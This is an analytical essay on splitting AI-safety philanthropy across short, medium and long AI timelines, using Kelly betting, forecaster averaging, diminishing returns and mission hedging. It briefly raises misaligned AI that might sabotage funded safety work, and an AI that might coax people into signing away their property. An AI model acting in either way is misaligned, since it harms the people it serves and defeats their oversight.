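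The fund could shrink towards two other reference points, but neither is very good. The first is equal probabilities, which depend on how the fund divides up the scenarios. Splitting the long scenario in two would raise its combined share from a third to a half. The second is other funders' spending, treated as bets. In the example, they put 7% of their money on short timelines, 27% on medium and 67% on long. But funders will have longer to spend money if AI arrives late, so their spending may be weak evidence of what they believe.

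The average of other forecasters' beliefs is a natural substitute for a market price, because of a known result that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates. If people with equal bankrolls bet against one another by the Kelly rule, the price settles at the average of their beliefs. If the two forecasters in the example did this, a contract that pays $1 if timelines are short would cost 20 cents, the average of their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1.

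Averaging isn't always the right way to combine opinions. In an example from *Never Go Full Kelly*, one person thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob is the killer because of a bloody sock, and another thinks the chance is 20% because of an overheard conversation. Somebody who knows both clues may reasonably end up above 40%. Averaging works better when people have seen mostly the same evidence and disagree about how to read it. AI forecasters are probably closer to that case, since they rely heavily on public evidence.

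### The example with two forecasters

The fund's own forecaster gives short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second forecaster gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Averaging the two equally gives 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35, so under the proportional rule the fund would allocate $20m, $45m and $35m instead of $30m, $50m and $20m.

With logarithmic value, the cost of using the wrong probabilities converts neatly into money. If the fund divides its budget by probabilities q when the right ones are p, the expected loss in log value is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the scenarios. If the fund's own forecaster is right and it follows the second one, this sum is

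0.3 × log(3) + 0.5 × log(1.25) + 0.2 × log(0.4) = 0.258.

A loss of 0.258 on the logarithmic scale is as bad as losing about 23% of the budget, so the fund does as much expected good as it would have done with $77m and the right probabilities. Losses in the other cases can be converted the same way.

| Probabilities the fund uses | Loss if its own forecaster is right | Loss if the second forecaster is right |
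| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own forecaster's | 0% | 23% |
| Second forecaster's | 23% | 0% |
| Even mix | 6% | 6% |
| 80% its own, 20% second's | 1% | 15% |

Aldous and Bruss explain why the even mix does so well. In smooth problems like this one, the loss from an error grows with the square of the error. The even mix is half as far from each forecaster as they are from each other, so it loses about a quarter as much as following the wrong forecaster. Even a small amount of shrinkage can save much more than it loses. Giving the second forecaster a weight of 20% costs 1% of the budget if the fund's own forecaster is right, and saves about 8% if the second is right.

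The fund should lean less towards short timelines if it also counts other people's spending. The topping-up rule gives $81m to short timelines and $19m to medium with the fund's own forecaster's probabilities, and about $58m and $42m with the even mix. If the difficulty in each scenario is again somewhere between $10m and $100bn on a logarithmic scale, the fund raises the overall chance of success by these amounts, in percentage points.

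| Probabilities the fund uses | Short / medium / long | Gain if its own forecaster is right | Gain if the second forecaster is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own forecaster's | $81m / $19m / $0 | 3.63 | 1.44 |
| Even mix | $58m / $42m / $0 | 3.54 | 1.67 |
| Second forecaster's | $20m / $80m / $0 | 2.92 | 1.83 |

With the even mix, the fund loses less than 0.2 points whichever forecaster is right, compared with 0.4 or 0.7 points if it follows the wrong one. Long timelines get nothing in any row, even though the second forecaster thinks they are the most likely, because others will already have spent $500m on them. All the money that shrinkage takes from short timelines goes to medium ones.

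Shrinkage matters less to a fund that assumes constant leverage. If leverage is equal across scenarios, the fund puts all its money on the most likely one, which is medium under both its own forecaster and the even mix. Averaging changes its plan only when it changes which scenario is most likely.

The fund would ideally weight the forecasters by their accuracy. Aldous and Bruss show that forecasting tournaments can measure relative accuracy. Participants give probabilities for many events and receive penalties equal to their squared errors. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but chance adds the same penalty to everyone's score, so differences in score show who is more accurate if there are many questions. With 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error is 15 percentage points beats one with a typical error of 20 only about 75% of the time.

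A tournament on other questions can show who forecasts well in general, but not how far off anyone is on timelines, so the fund has no measured value of s to put into the shrinkage formula. If the fund can't tell which forecasters are more accurate, an even mix of their forecasts is a reasonable default, and the table suggests that small errors in the weights will do little harm.

### Aversion to ambiguity

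Some donors may refuse to average the forecasts. If they don't know how reliable each forecaster is, they may think that using a single probability would overstate what they know. They can instead keep both forecasts and choose a plan that does reasonably well on either. Economists call a preference for such plans ambiguity aversion. Buchak argues that it can be a good reason, independent of risk aversion, to divide money between charities.

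The most cautious version judges each plan by whichever forecast gives it the lower expected value. For a fund with logarithmic value in its own spending, the best plan by this standard gives $23.6m to short timelines, $46.8m to medium and $29.6m to long. This plan has the same expected value under both forecasts, so the fund doesn't need to know which is right. It also spreads the money more evenly than the plan based on the fund's own forecaster.

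The result changes when the fund counts other people's spending. However the fund divides its $100m, its own forecaster's probabilities now give a lower chance of success than the second forecaster's, because its own forecaster puts more weight on the scenarios where others will have spent less. With $81m on short timelines and $19m on medium, the chance is about 34% by its own forecaster's probabilities and 37% by the second's. An ambiguity-averse fund, which prepares for the worse forecast, should therefore ignore the second forecaster and keep this split, although averaging the two forecasts would have led it to hedge.

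Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, gives a reason to resist this kind of caution by arguing that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Snowden was replying to arguments about risk, but a donor needs one set of probabilities to calculate expected welfare, and so has to average. Donors who accept this should use the even mix.

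### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) presents the current case for caution about timeline probabilities. Ord thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than join the usual debate about whether timelines are short or long.

The main reason to doubt a narrow range of timelines is that well-informed people disagree so much. To be confident in such a range, a person has to think that very few of their peers see the matter more clearly than they do, when about half of them do. The experts also come from different fields and use different kinds of evidence, and nobody is well placed to judge all of it.

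Ord adds that many experts are already less certain than their reputations suggest. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, gives an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Ord suggests that simply mixing the distributions of three well-known forecasters who disagree is a reasonable approach.

Demski's objection doesn't apply to this advice, because Ord asks people to be cautious when they form a probability, not to discount one they have already averaged. A mixture of conflicting forecasts is broad even if each forecast is narrow, and a funder can bet on that mixture without shrinking the bet further. In the example, following Ord means replacing the fund's own forecaster with the even mix.

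Ord rejects two other responses to uncertainty. The first is to plan only for a late date, as a government minister might after hearing that experts can't rule one out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world and only crude responses are left.

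Funders with a broad distribution over AI arrival dates need not split their money in proportion to the probabilities. Ord would have society as a whole put somewhat more into early dates than their probability alone warrants, because people would be least prepared if AI arrived early. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk do this, and that they may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date. Some readers replied that short timelines deserve the extra weight because they offer more leverage, which is a separate question from how likely they are.

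Averaging also can't remove errors that forecasters share. Ord reproduces a graph of the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the time until AI reaches human level. That forecast fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. The forecasters probably had good reasons to change their minds, but they changed them together, so a fund that shrank its estimates towards the early average would have moved them towards a number the forecasters were about to abandon. This is a reason to make a distribution somewhat broader than the spread of current forecasts, though it doesn't settle how much broader.

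## How fast returns diminish, and whether donors' fortunes move together

Two funds that agree on every probability can still divide their money very differently if they disagree about curvature. Suppose first that the fund in the example is the only spender and that the good done in every scenario has the same constant curvature c. Once a scenario has received x, its next dollar is worth p/x^c. Setting this equal across scenarios makes each one's share of the money proportional to

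p^(1/c).

At curvature 1, this is the proportional rule. At lower curvatures the exponent is above 1, so the division of money exaggerates differences in probability, while higher curvatures shrink them. For example, medium timelines are 1.67 times as likely as short ones, but at a curvature of 0.375 they get nearly four times as much money.

If others will have spent $50m, $200m and $500m under short, medium and long timelines, the same rule applies to total spending, and curvature has a different effect. The table shows the fund's grants for each timeline, in millions of dollars.

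| Curvature | Fund is the only spender | Others spend too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 | 19 / 74 / 6 | 21 / 79 / 0 |
| 0.7 | 28 / 57 / 15 | 64 / 36 / 0 |
| 1 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 81 / 19 / 0 |
| 2 | 32 / 42 / 26 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

More curvature leads a lone fund to split its money more evenly, but it leads a fund among other donors to give more to whatever the other donors have neglected. At curvature 0.375, the fund's first dollar does only 1% more good on short timelines than on medium ones. At curvature 1 it does 2.4 times as much good, and at curvature 2 nearly ten times as much.

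### Two estimates from global health

The lowest figure in the table comes from Open Philanthropy's *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause*, which Favaloro and Berger wrote in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that also funds AI safety, needed to know how far the value of a marginal grant to GiveWell's recommended charities would fall as funding grew. Favaloro and Berger fitted a curve of constant curvature to GiveWell's projections of its future giving opportunities, which gave 0.375. At that value, doubling the funding makes the next dollar 23% less useful.

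They were quite uncertain about the projections and did not want to defend them independently. They also didn't expect the figure to hold for other kinds of work. GiveWell's charities mostly buy goods such as mosquito nets, and can buy more of them without much loss of quality. Research and advocacy depend more on people, and Open Philanthropy started by assuming that returns to such work are closer to logarithmic. A timeline fund pays mainly for research and policy work, so it has little reason to adopt 0.375.

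In a 2020 essay on investing, Dickens estimated the curvature for global poverty from three guesses. The first was that the best charities do 10 times as much good per dollar as handing cash to very poor people. The others were how much donors and governments had already spent well, and how much more they could spend before the best remaining option was no better than cash. If curvature is constant, it must equal

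log(10) / log(total spending when the advantage is gone / total spending so far).

| Spent well so far | Further room | Implied curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000bn | $100bn | 24 |
| $1,000bn | $1,000bn | 3.3 |
| $100bn | $1,000bn | 1.0 |

Dickens rejected 24 as highly implausible, which leaves a range from about 1 to over 3. He made up the inputs, choosing figures that seemed plausible, so the exercise mostly shows how much the answer depends on the remaining room for funding. Returns to cash transfers came out nearly linear, because the world's millionth-poorest person is about as poor as the poorest.

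### Starting from households

Trammell argues for a curvature above 1 by considering the people whom philanthropy helps. A donor who supports one destitute but otherwise typical household should be as cautious about money as that household would be. The same is true of a donor who supports a thousand identical households, since each gets a thousandth of the budget. Published estimates of individuals' curvature are mostly well above 1. Trammell notes a review by Elminejad and colleagues, who found that journals had favoured high estimates. After they corrected for this, one group of estimates centred on 1, while the group more relevant to investing stayed well above it.

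Trammell calls this argument very weak, but still considers it a better starting point than logarithmic value. It is weak partly because individuals don't have a single curvature. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimated several kinds of curvature from people's answers to hypothetical choices, including choices about risk, spending now or later, and how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The medians for the different kinds ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, with the highest values coming from choices involving altruism.

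The argument from households also applies poorly to AI safety. A grant to a research group doesn't raise anyone's consumption, and the rate at which extra meals lose value is little guide to the value of a hundredth researcher. Trammell's general warning still holds, because a donor can't infer low curvature just from having charitable aims.

### Pooling many projects

A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that even if curvature is high for each household or project, it is much lower for a funder who can choose among many. Suppose every household has logarithmic utility, but some are poorer or easier to reach. The first million dollars goes to a very poor region where transfers are cheap. The second million is split between that region and the next best one. Because the money keeps spreading to new people, the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly than it would if one household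 received it all.

Trammell has a simple model of this, in which many equally important causes are ranked by how much others have already spent on them, and that amount rises steadily along the ranking. The funder brings the most neglected causes up to a common level of funding. Doubling that level doubles both the number of causes that receive money and the average amount each receives, so it takes four times the budget. If value is logarithmic in each cause, quadrupling the budget therefore halves the value of the next dollar, which is a curvature of 0.5 instead of 1. Whatever the curvature within each cause, the curvature for the whole budget is half as large. It is less than half as large if existing funding rises steeply at first and then levels off.

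How much pooling flattens the curve depends on how much the options differ. When they are identical and nobody else funds them, as with Trammell's thousand households, pooling doesn't flatten it. Trammell accepted that pooling could by itself change the conclusion about how much risk donors should take, but not that it clearly outweighs all the opposing considerations.

AI safety has many small organisations, so a fund could spread its money across them. Tomasik thinks returns fall steeply for a small start-up charity, and that donors learn from funding several. *When should altruists be financially risk averse* asks whether giving seed money to many such charities would make returns roughly linear, and answers only "In theory, maybe." Spreading money this way works only if the fund can find enough good organisations that others haven't already paid for. The essay on extreme risk neutrality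 describes returns falling steeply in AI safety, which suggests that funders can't find enough of them.

When a timeline fund sets its curvature, it should count only the pooling that happens within each scenario. Dividing money between short, medium and long timelines is also a kind of pooling, but the formula for the split already includes it, so lowering the curvature for it as well would count the same effect twice.

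### Estimates for AI safety

No public estimate of curvature for AI safety is based on data. Open Philanthropy's staff have worked on estimates for causes other than global health, but when Trammell wrote, these were preliminary and the staff making them didn't want them published. Dickens assumed logarithmic returns for research on existential risks, citing Cotton-Barratt's argument and conversations with a few people in the field.

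The most explicit guesses come from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which models how quickly funders should spend the money set aside for AI risk. In the model, each year's spending adds to a stock of research, including technical knowledge and trained researchers, and a stock of influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. Both have diminishing returns. Cook guessed that the amount added grows with spending to the power 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence.

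A power of 0.3 means a curvature of 0.7, and a power of 0.2 means a curvature of 0.8. If funders double a year's research budget, they get 1.23 times as much new research, and the next dollar is worth 38% less than it was before the doubling. Cook's 90% intervals correspond to curvatures from 0.4 to 0.9 for research and from 0.5 to 0.9 for influence. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, "sometimes no more", and Corlouer didn't necessarily endorse the figures. They suggested that somebody could estimate the research figure from citations or from researchers' output.

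These curvatures describe how money turns into research and influence. In the model, the stocks of research and influence then determine the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom of the curve, each step of progress adds more to the chance of success than the last, which partly offsets the diminishing returns to spending. Near the top, each step adds less.

Cook and Corlouer also varied the money that funders start with. The model's score, a discounted chance of success, is about 22% with $2bn, 32% with $4bn and 39% with $6bn. The second $2bn therefore adds about 10 points and the third about 7, roughly what a constant curvature of 0.7 would give. Returns fall faster with much larger budgets, and ten times the original $4bn gives a score of only 67%.

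In another model by Trammell, a catastrophe happens only if every one of a set of independent safeguards fails, and each extra $100m buys a safeguard that halves the remaining risk. Curvature then starts at zero and rises in proportion to total spending. At the spending levels in the example, it would be about 0.35 for short timelines (where others have spent $50m), 1.4 for medium and 3.5 for long. If the risk without any safeguards is the same in all three, the fund should give $88m to short timelines and $12m to medium, which is close to the logarithmic answer even though the curvatures differ widely.

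### What a wrong guess costs

A fund can check how much harm assuming the wrong curvature would do. For the example that includes others' spending, the table shows how much of the greatest possible gain the fund would miss if it chose its split using a curvature on the left and the true curvature were one on the right.

| Assumed curvature | Short / medium | True value 0.375 | True value 1 | True value 2 |
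| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 | $21m / $79m | 0% | 18% | 37% |
| 0.7 | $64m / $36m | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | $81m / $19m | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | $100m / $0 | 15% | 1% | 0% |

Assuming too little curvature here loses more of the possible gain than assuming too much, because it leads the fund to neglect the scenario that everyone else has neglected. Cook's 0.7 is a guess, but a fund that used it would miss no more than about 6% of the possible gain, wherever in this range the true curvature lies. None of these estimates for charitable work that depends on people is close to zero. If curvature were that low, the fund should put everything on medium timelines, as Bankman-Fried's reasoning implies.

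All of this treats other people's spending as a known figure. It isn't one, and it may depend on which timeline comes about.

### A thousand managers

The case for large bets relies on each donor having only a small share of the total money. Trammell explains what is missing from this argument by imagining a billionaire who wants to hold 60% of a $1bn fortune in stocks and 40% in bonds, and who gives 1,000 managers $1m each to invest. If 999 of them hold 60% stocks, the last one should too. Controlling only a thousandth of the money is not a reason to put the whole $1m in stocks, because when stocks fall, all the managers lose money together and each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to the billionaire.

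Donors to one cause are in the same position as the managers if they all own similar assets. Suppose 1,000 donors have $1m each, the good they do is logarithmic in their combined wealth, and each can bet at even money on a coin with a 60% chance of heads. If each donor bets everything on a separate coin, they will almost always end up with between $1.1bn and $1.3bn in total. If they all bet everything on the same toss, the cause has a 40% chance of being left with no money. On a shared toss, each donor should stake only 20% of their money, the ordinary Kelly fraction, however small their share of the total.

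The exception, as in Christiano's argument, is a private bet unrelated to other donors' wealth. Start-ups are probably the most important private bets open to donors, but they are only partly private, because start-ups, especially in technology, tend to do particularly badly when the whole stock market falls. FTX failed in the same year that cryptocurrencies crashed and Meta and Asana, the source of much of Open Philanthropy's money, lost most of their value. Trammell concludes that if some donors found start-ups, others who support the same causes should invest more cautiously to balance them.

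Dickens had argued that a sole funder with $10m who expects the cause's funding to grow to $30m could treat the other $20m as cash already in the bank, and so take three times as much risk with the $10m. This works if the later money is nearly certain to arrive. Trammell thinks the later money is more like a risky stock, since causes go in and out of fashion and new donors are often founders of technology companies. In that case, the funder should hold safer assets, so as to have money when other donors don't.

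The Open Philanthropy researcher doubted that this matters much in global health. Besides charity, poor people in poor countries rely on government budgets, foreign aid and their own farming, none of which follows the stock market closely from year to year. The researcher agreed that these resources probably rise and fall with donors' assets over several decades. Trammell thinks the link might be strong enough to make the 0.375 estimate far too low as a guide to investing. The researcher thought the link was very unlikely to bring the figure above 1.

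This dispute about investing also affects which estimate of curvature a timeline fund should use. Some estimates hold everyone else's spending fixed, and others let it vary with the donor's own wealth. The fund should use the first kind and enter other people's expected spending separately for each scenario. If it also raised the curvature to allow for shared luck, it would count the correlation between donors' fortunes twice.

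### Donors who own AI shares

AI safety depends on a small number of donors and has no equivalent of foreign aid budgets to steady its funding. Many of the people likely to give next hold their wealth in AI companies. Anthropic applied to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Other people with shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies have also promised to donate but haven't yet been able to sell. These pledges don't commit the money to AI safety, so nobody can say how much the field will get, but the amount will depend heavily on the price of AI shares.

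Critics of the philosopher Will MacAskill made this point in August 2026, after he suggested that large donors invest now and give most of their money away later. They imagined a donor who could give $1bn this year and supply half of all the relevant philanthropic money. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold in AI shares, the donor will have $10bn to give. But future donors who already own AI shares, and who might otherwise give $100bn a year, will have made the same tenfold gain and could give a trillion dollars a year. The donor's $10bn would be about 1% of that.

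Most of that fall happens because so many new donors arrive. Growth in share prices multiplies the donor's money and everyone else's by the same factor, so it leaves the donor's share unchanged. If value is logarithmic in the total, a gain that all donors make together doesn't let any one of them do more good.

### When others get rich in one scenario

For a fund choosing between timelines, shared gains matter most if they are larger in some scenarios than in others. If AI is about to transform the world, investors may well notice, and AI shares may rise steeply beforehand. Donors who own them would then have far more to spend in the short scenario than if progress were slow. The fund's estimate that others will spend $50m on short timelines could therefore be much too low, even if it is about right at today's share prices.

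Suppose other donors will give $150m to short timelines, and the figures for medium and long timelines stay the same. With the fund's $100m, short and medium timelines will receive $450m in total. Their probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 5, so with logarithmic value short timelines should get three eighths of this, or about $169m. The fund therefore adds $19m to the other donors' $150m and gives its remaining $81m to medium timelines. This is the reverse of its original split, although the probabilities haven't changed.

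| Others' spending on short timelines | Fund's grants to short | Fund's grants to medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50m | $81m | $19m |
| $100m | $50m | $50m |
| $150m | $19m | $81m |
| $180m or more | $0 | $100m |

The shift away from short timelines happens at every curvature considered so far. If others spend $150m on short timelines, the fund should give them nothing at curvatures of 0.375 and 0.7, and $46m at curvature 2. Even a fund that estimates curvature carefully could therefore divide its money badly if it uses today's figure for others' spending.

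If a general boom instead tripled others' spending in all three scenarios, to $150m, $600m and $1,500m, the fund should put its whole $100m into short timelines. Spending there would still be lowest relative to the scenario's probability, and $100m would no longer be enough to close the gap. To decide which way to move its money, the fund therefore needs to estimate how much richer AI donors would be if AI came soon than if it came late, not just whether they are getting richer.

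AI shares also might not soar before an early transformation. Trammell points out that safety money could be most needed in scenarios where AI causes chaos instead of profits, and markets might not do well then. A fund that thinks others are equally likely to spend $50m or $150m on short timelines should give about $60m to short timelines and $40m to medium ones. If it were sure that others would spend the $100m average, it would give only $50m to short timelines.

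A slump in the long scenario would probably matter less. If AI progress stalls and AI shares collapse, other funders might never spend the expected $500m on long timelines. But the fund should move money from its original split to long timelines only if their spending there would fall below about $88m.

Wealth that appears just before AI transforms the world may also arrive too late to buy much. Donors have to sell their shares and find projects to fund, and organisations need time to hire. In Cook and Corlouer's model, returns diminish within each year, so spending $150m on research in one year adds less than half as much as spending $50m a year for three years. The fund should therefore discount what others are likely to spend at the last minute. If only half of the extra $100m is useful in time, others' spending on short timelines counts as $100m, and the fund should divide its own money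 equally between short and medium timelines.

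## Whether money bet on a timeline comes back

The growth argument for Kelly betting only works if the bettor can bet the winnings again. Grants for direct work on a timeline scenario buy research or policy and return no cash, while grants that build the field return trained people and sometimes new donors. Investments and wagers return money, but a bet that AI will arrive early may pay out when money is no longer useful.

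### Grants for direct work

A fund that pays for safety work in case AI arrives early doesn't get its money back if it does, so there is a single round of betting and compounding doesn't apply. A fund that predicted the date correctly might attract other donors, but nobody will know it was right until AI arrives.

Paying the money out over several years doesn't add rounds of betting either, because the fund can revise its decisions each year but its budget only shrinks. In May 2026, Dickens published a model of this kind of giving that produces something like the proportional rule without any betting.

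Dickens would like to give the same amount every year until the singularity, because early donations have time to compound and late ones benefit from better information. That means giving 20% of the starting money each year if the singularity is five years away, or 10% if it is ten years away. A donor who thinks the two dates are equally likely puts half the money into each plan, and so gives 15% a year for five years and then, if the singularity hasn't come, 5% a year for five more.

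The full model uses a spread of dates with a median of seven years. Its recommended schedule is to give about 20% of the money in the first year and less in each later year. Dickens suggests recalculating before every donation.

Each date gets a share of the money equal to its probability, as each horse does under the proportional rule. But the spending plans for different dates overlap, unlike bets on horses. If the singularity comes after five years, the donor will already have given away 75% of the money, because the donor was also giving under the ten-year plan.

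Dickens's split is a rule of thumb. A donor who valued each year's giving logarithmically, and counted only the years before the singularity, would get a slightly different answer. That donor should give each year a share proportional to the chance that the singularity hasn't yet happened. In the example, this is 13.3% a year for five years and then 6.7% a year. Investment returns don't affect these shares, just as the odds don't affect how the bettor divides money in the race.

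### Grants that build the field

Compounding does apply to a grant that trains researchers, since some of them will go on to train others. Suppose a programme needs three years to turn newcomers into people who can run programmes of their own. There is time for about one round of training if AI arrives in 2029, two if it arrives at Dickens's seven-year median, and about four if it arrives at Ord's median date of 2038.

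The growth theorem isn't much use over only four rounds. After four tosses of the 60% coin, a gambler who stakes twice the Kelly amount still has a 48% chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor. The rounds also depend on the same arrival date. A funder can spread the risk that individual programmes fail, but early AI would cut all of them short at once.

Compounding mainly supports giving early. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, responds to MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30–50% would be better, partly because new organisations need time to work out what to do, build trust and become credible to outsiders. Money that arrives later can't replace that time. *We need unhobbled donors* similarly doubts that, if timelines are short, new funders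 will be ready to spend much before AI transforms the world.

The two sides are closer on field-building than their percentages suggest. MacAskill also thinks the best option will often be to spend now on making later giving larger and more effective. Carol N replies that most ordinary grants already do this, because they create organisations that can absorb more money later, and because they show which approaches work.

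### Investments and wagers that return money

Investments come closest to Kelly's conditions. An investor can sell AI shares on any trading day and put the proceeds into something else, and so could bet hundreds of times a year until AI arrives.

The two sides are less equal in a series of yearly bets on when AI will arrive. Someone who bets each year that it won't arrive wins every year until it does and can restake the winnings, while someone who bets that it will arrive wins only in the final year, when there are no later bets to stake the winnings on.

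In both cases the investor has to decide how much money to have if AI arrives early and how much if it doesn't. Suppose one kind of claim pays out if AI arrives by a certain date, and another kind pays out if it doesn't. Suppose also that, for a donor with a given amount of money, an extra dollar is worth w times as much after early arrival as it is in the other case. If p is the probability of early arrival and a is the share of wealth in claims that pay on it, a donor with logarithmic utility should maximise

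p × w × log(a) + (1 − p) × log(1 − a).

As in a race, the prices of the claims drop out, and the best share is

a = p × w / (p × w + 1 − p),

so the donor holds the two kinds of claim in proportion to probability times the value of money.

| Value of money after early arrival (w) | Share in early claims if p = 0.5 | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
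| 3 | 75% | 56% | 25% |

If early and late arrival are equally likely, a donor who sets w at 0.2 puts one sixth of their wealth into claims on early arrival and the rest into claims on late arrival. A donor who sets w at 3 puts three quarters into claims on early arrival and the rest into claims on late arrival. If the claims are fairly priced at 50 cents per dollar paid out, the first donor turns $100m into $33m if AI comes early and $167m if it comes late. The second donor ends up with $150m if it comes early and $50m if it comes late.

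The last two columns use the two forecasters' probabilities for short timelines. Moving w from 0.2 to 3 changes the answer more than switching forecasters does, so a donor who invests can gain more from thinking about w than from refining the probability.

The greater the curvature, the less the donor should respond to w. At even probabilities and fair prices, raising w from 0.2 to 3 raises the share from 4% to 90% at curvature 0.5, but only from 31% to 63% at curvature 2. A risk-neutral donor should put everything on the side where money is more valuable.

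The value of w is an average over everything that might follow early arrival. A donor might think that money is useless after four out of five early arrivals and keeps its usual value after the fifth, which gives a w of 0.2. Another might think it is useless half the time and six times as valuable the other half, which gives 3. A donor can therefore think disaster is fairly likely and still want most of their money to pay out if AI comes early.

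### What money is worth once AI arrives

Dickens sets w at zero, on the working assumption that money stops mattering after the singularity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the same view in a passage that a reader quotes under Carol N's essay. He expects that after an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly improves AI), people will be dead, will have already lost, or will be winning with plenty of funding. In the last case, he writes, "the points of highest leverage will be gone".

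People might also lose ownership of their money. *On owning galaxies* argues that even an AI that nominally respected property rights could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything over. A comment on it describes the opposite outcome, in which aligned AI gives companies and policymakers good advice, the present economy develops gradually into the new one, and money remains valuable.

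The case for a high w depends on what donors could buy during the transition. Ajeya Cotra, who was helping to plan Open Philanthropy's grants, told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that more than 80% of its grant money pays people's salaries. Cotra said that AIs might do most of that work better in a few years, and that the money should then go mostly to computing power to run them. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that Open Philanthropy's best plan might be to hold billions of dollars for that moment and spend them very quickly.

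MacAskill makes a broader case for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with Tom Davidson. A donor who invests in AI could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100, then spend it when AI can replace human staff. Organisations now struggle to grow because they have to hire people, and AI labour would remove that limit. Forethought thinks the case is much weaker for small donors, who can already find good uses for all their money.

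Cotra's plan works only if there is a period of at least six months to a year when AI is very useful but not yet uncontrollable, and people notice when it begins. If AI goes from general competence to superintelligence within days or weeks, nobody will have time to spend the money. The plan also fails if AI becomes very good at improving AI before it is good at anything else. Misaligned AI might also sabotage the work donors pay for.

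Some work can't wait for AI labour. Cotra's example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. MacAskill worries that philanthropy may depend on learning from one real project after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

Cheap AI labour also raises w by less than it might seem. If a donor's value is logarithmic in their own spending, leverage makes no difference to them and w stays the same. w rises only if the donor adds to work that others have already paid for at the old price. In the running example, others will have spent $50m on short timelines. If the fund spent its $100m there as well, tenfold cheaper labour would make its last dollar about 1.4 times as valuable. For a donor with a few thousand dollars, it would make the last dollar about ten times as valuable. If everybody saved their money for the cheap labour, nobody's w would rise for this reason.

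MacAskill and Mowshowitz also disagree about what is left to achieve once humanity has survived. In the comments, Carol N explains that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. A donor who agrees still has a lot to influence after the worst danger has passed, but money then loses most of its use for a donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction.

The two sides are also partly discussing money that becomes available at different times. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for money that arrives after the transition, while Cotra's applies to money that is ready when the transition starts. The same donor could reasonably set w above 1 for AI shares that rise a year before the transition and close to zero for a contract that pays out after AI has taken over most work.

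### Mission hedging

Donors who set w above 1 have a reason to hold assets that gain value when the problem they work on gets worse, a strategy called mission hedging. If the problem is AI arriving early, the obvious choice is shares in AI companies. Dickens tested this idea in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022) and mostly rejected it.

In the essay, a donor is deciding whether to put the next dollar they invest into a basket of AI shares or a global portfolio of stocks and bonds. The AI shares have an expected return of 7% a year and a standard deviation of 25%, while the global portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 9%. Because the global portfolio is much steadier, the donor can borrow to buy more of it. With a somewhat larger share in stocks and enough borrowing to raise its standard deviation to 30%, its expected return is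 12%.

Dickens assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress, and set the curvature of the donor's utility function at 1.5 in the main list of assumptions and 2 in the appendix. Given these assumptions, the answer depended on how much AI progress varies and how closely AI shares follow it. Dickens estimated the variation from the revenues of whole industries, scores on AI benchmarks and timeline forecasts, and got standard deviations between about 4% and 20%. A simple basket, such as semiconductor shares, had a correlation of about 0.2 with AI progress, and Dickens took 0.5 as the upper limit for a well-designed basket.

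| Standard deviation of AI progress | Correlation at which hedging beats the global portfolio |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation |

Hedging did even worse against a portfolio of stocks picked for traits such as cheapness and recent gains, which Dickens expected to return 19% a year with borrowing. Hedging lost even with optimistic inputs. Dickens also tried a model in which wealth grows until AI arrives, and found no reasonable inputs that favoured hedging. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors shouldn't move their next dollar into a hedge.

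The main reason is the alternative's high expected return. If the enlarged portfolio is expected to return five percentage points more than AI shares, AI shares have to do five points better than usual to match it. A donor also gains less from hedging than a business does. A bakery with a 10% profit margin, whose only cost is wheat, loses about half its profit when wheat rises by 5%, so it has a strong reason to hedge. When AI progress is 5% faster than expected, the donor's money becomes only 5% more valuable.

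The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Even at the highest estimate of variation, one standard deviation of extra progress makes a dollar only about 20% more valuable, which corresponds to a w of roughly 1.2. The result therefore doesn't apply to a donor who thinks money will be worth three times as much if AI comes early. Dickens says the functions for the value of money were more or less made up, and that a different one could change the recommendation considerably.

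Two other assumptions favour the global portfolio. The first is that donors can borrow to raise the steadier portfolio's return. Dickens says that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge. The second is that the benchmark data still apply, although they end in 2021, when AI was a small part of what companies such as Google did. Shares in companies that do little except AI would probably follow AI progress more closely. But buying AI shares might speed up AI, and Dickens left that possible harm out of the calculation.

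### Expected returns on AI funds

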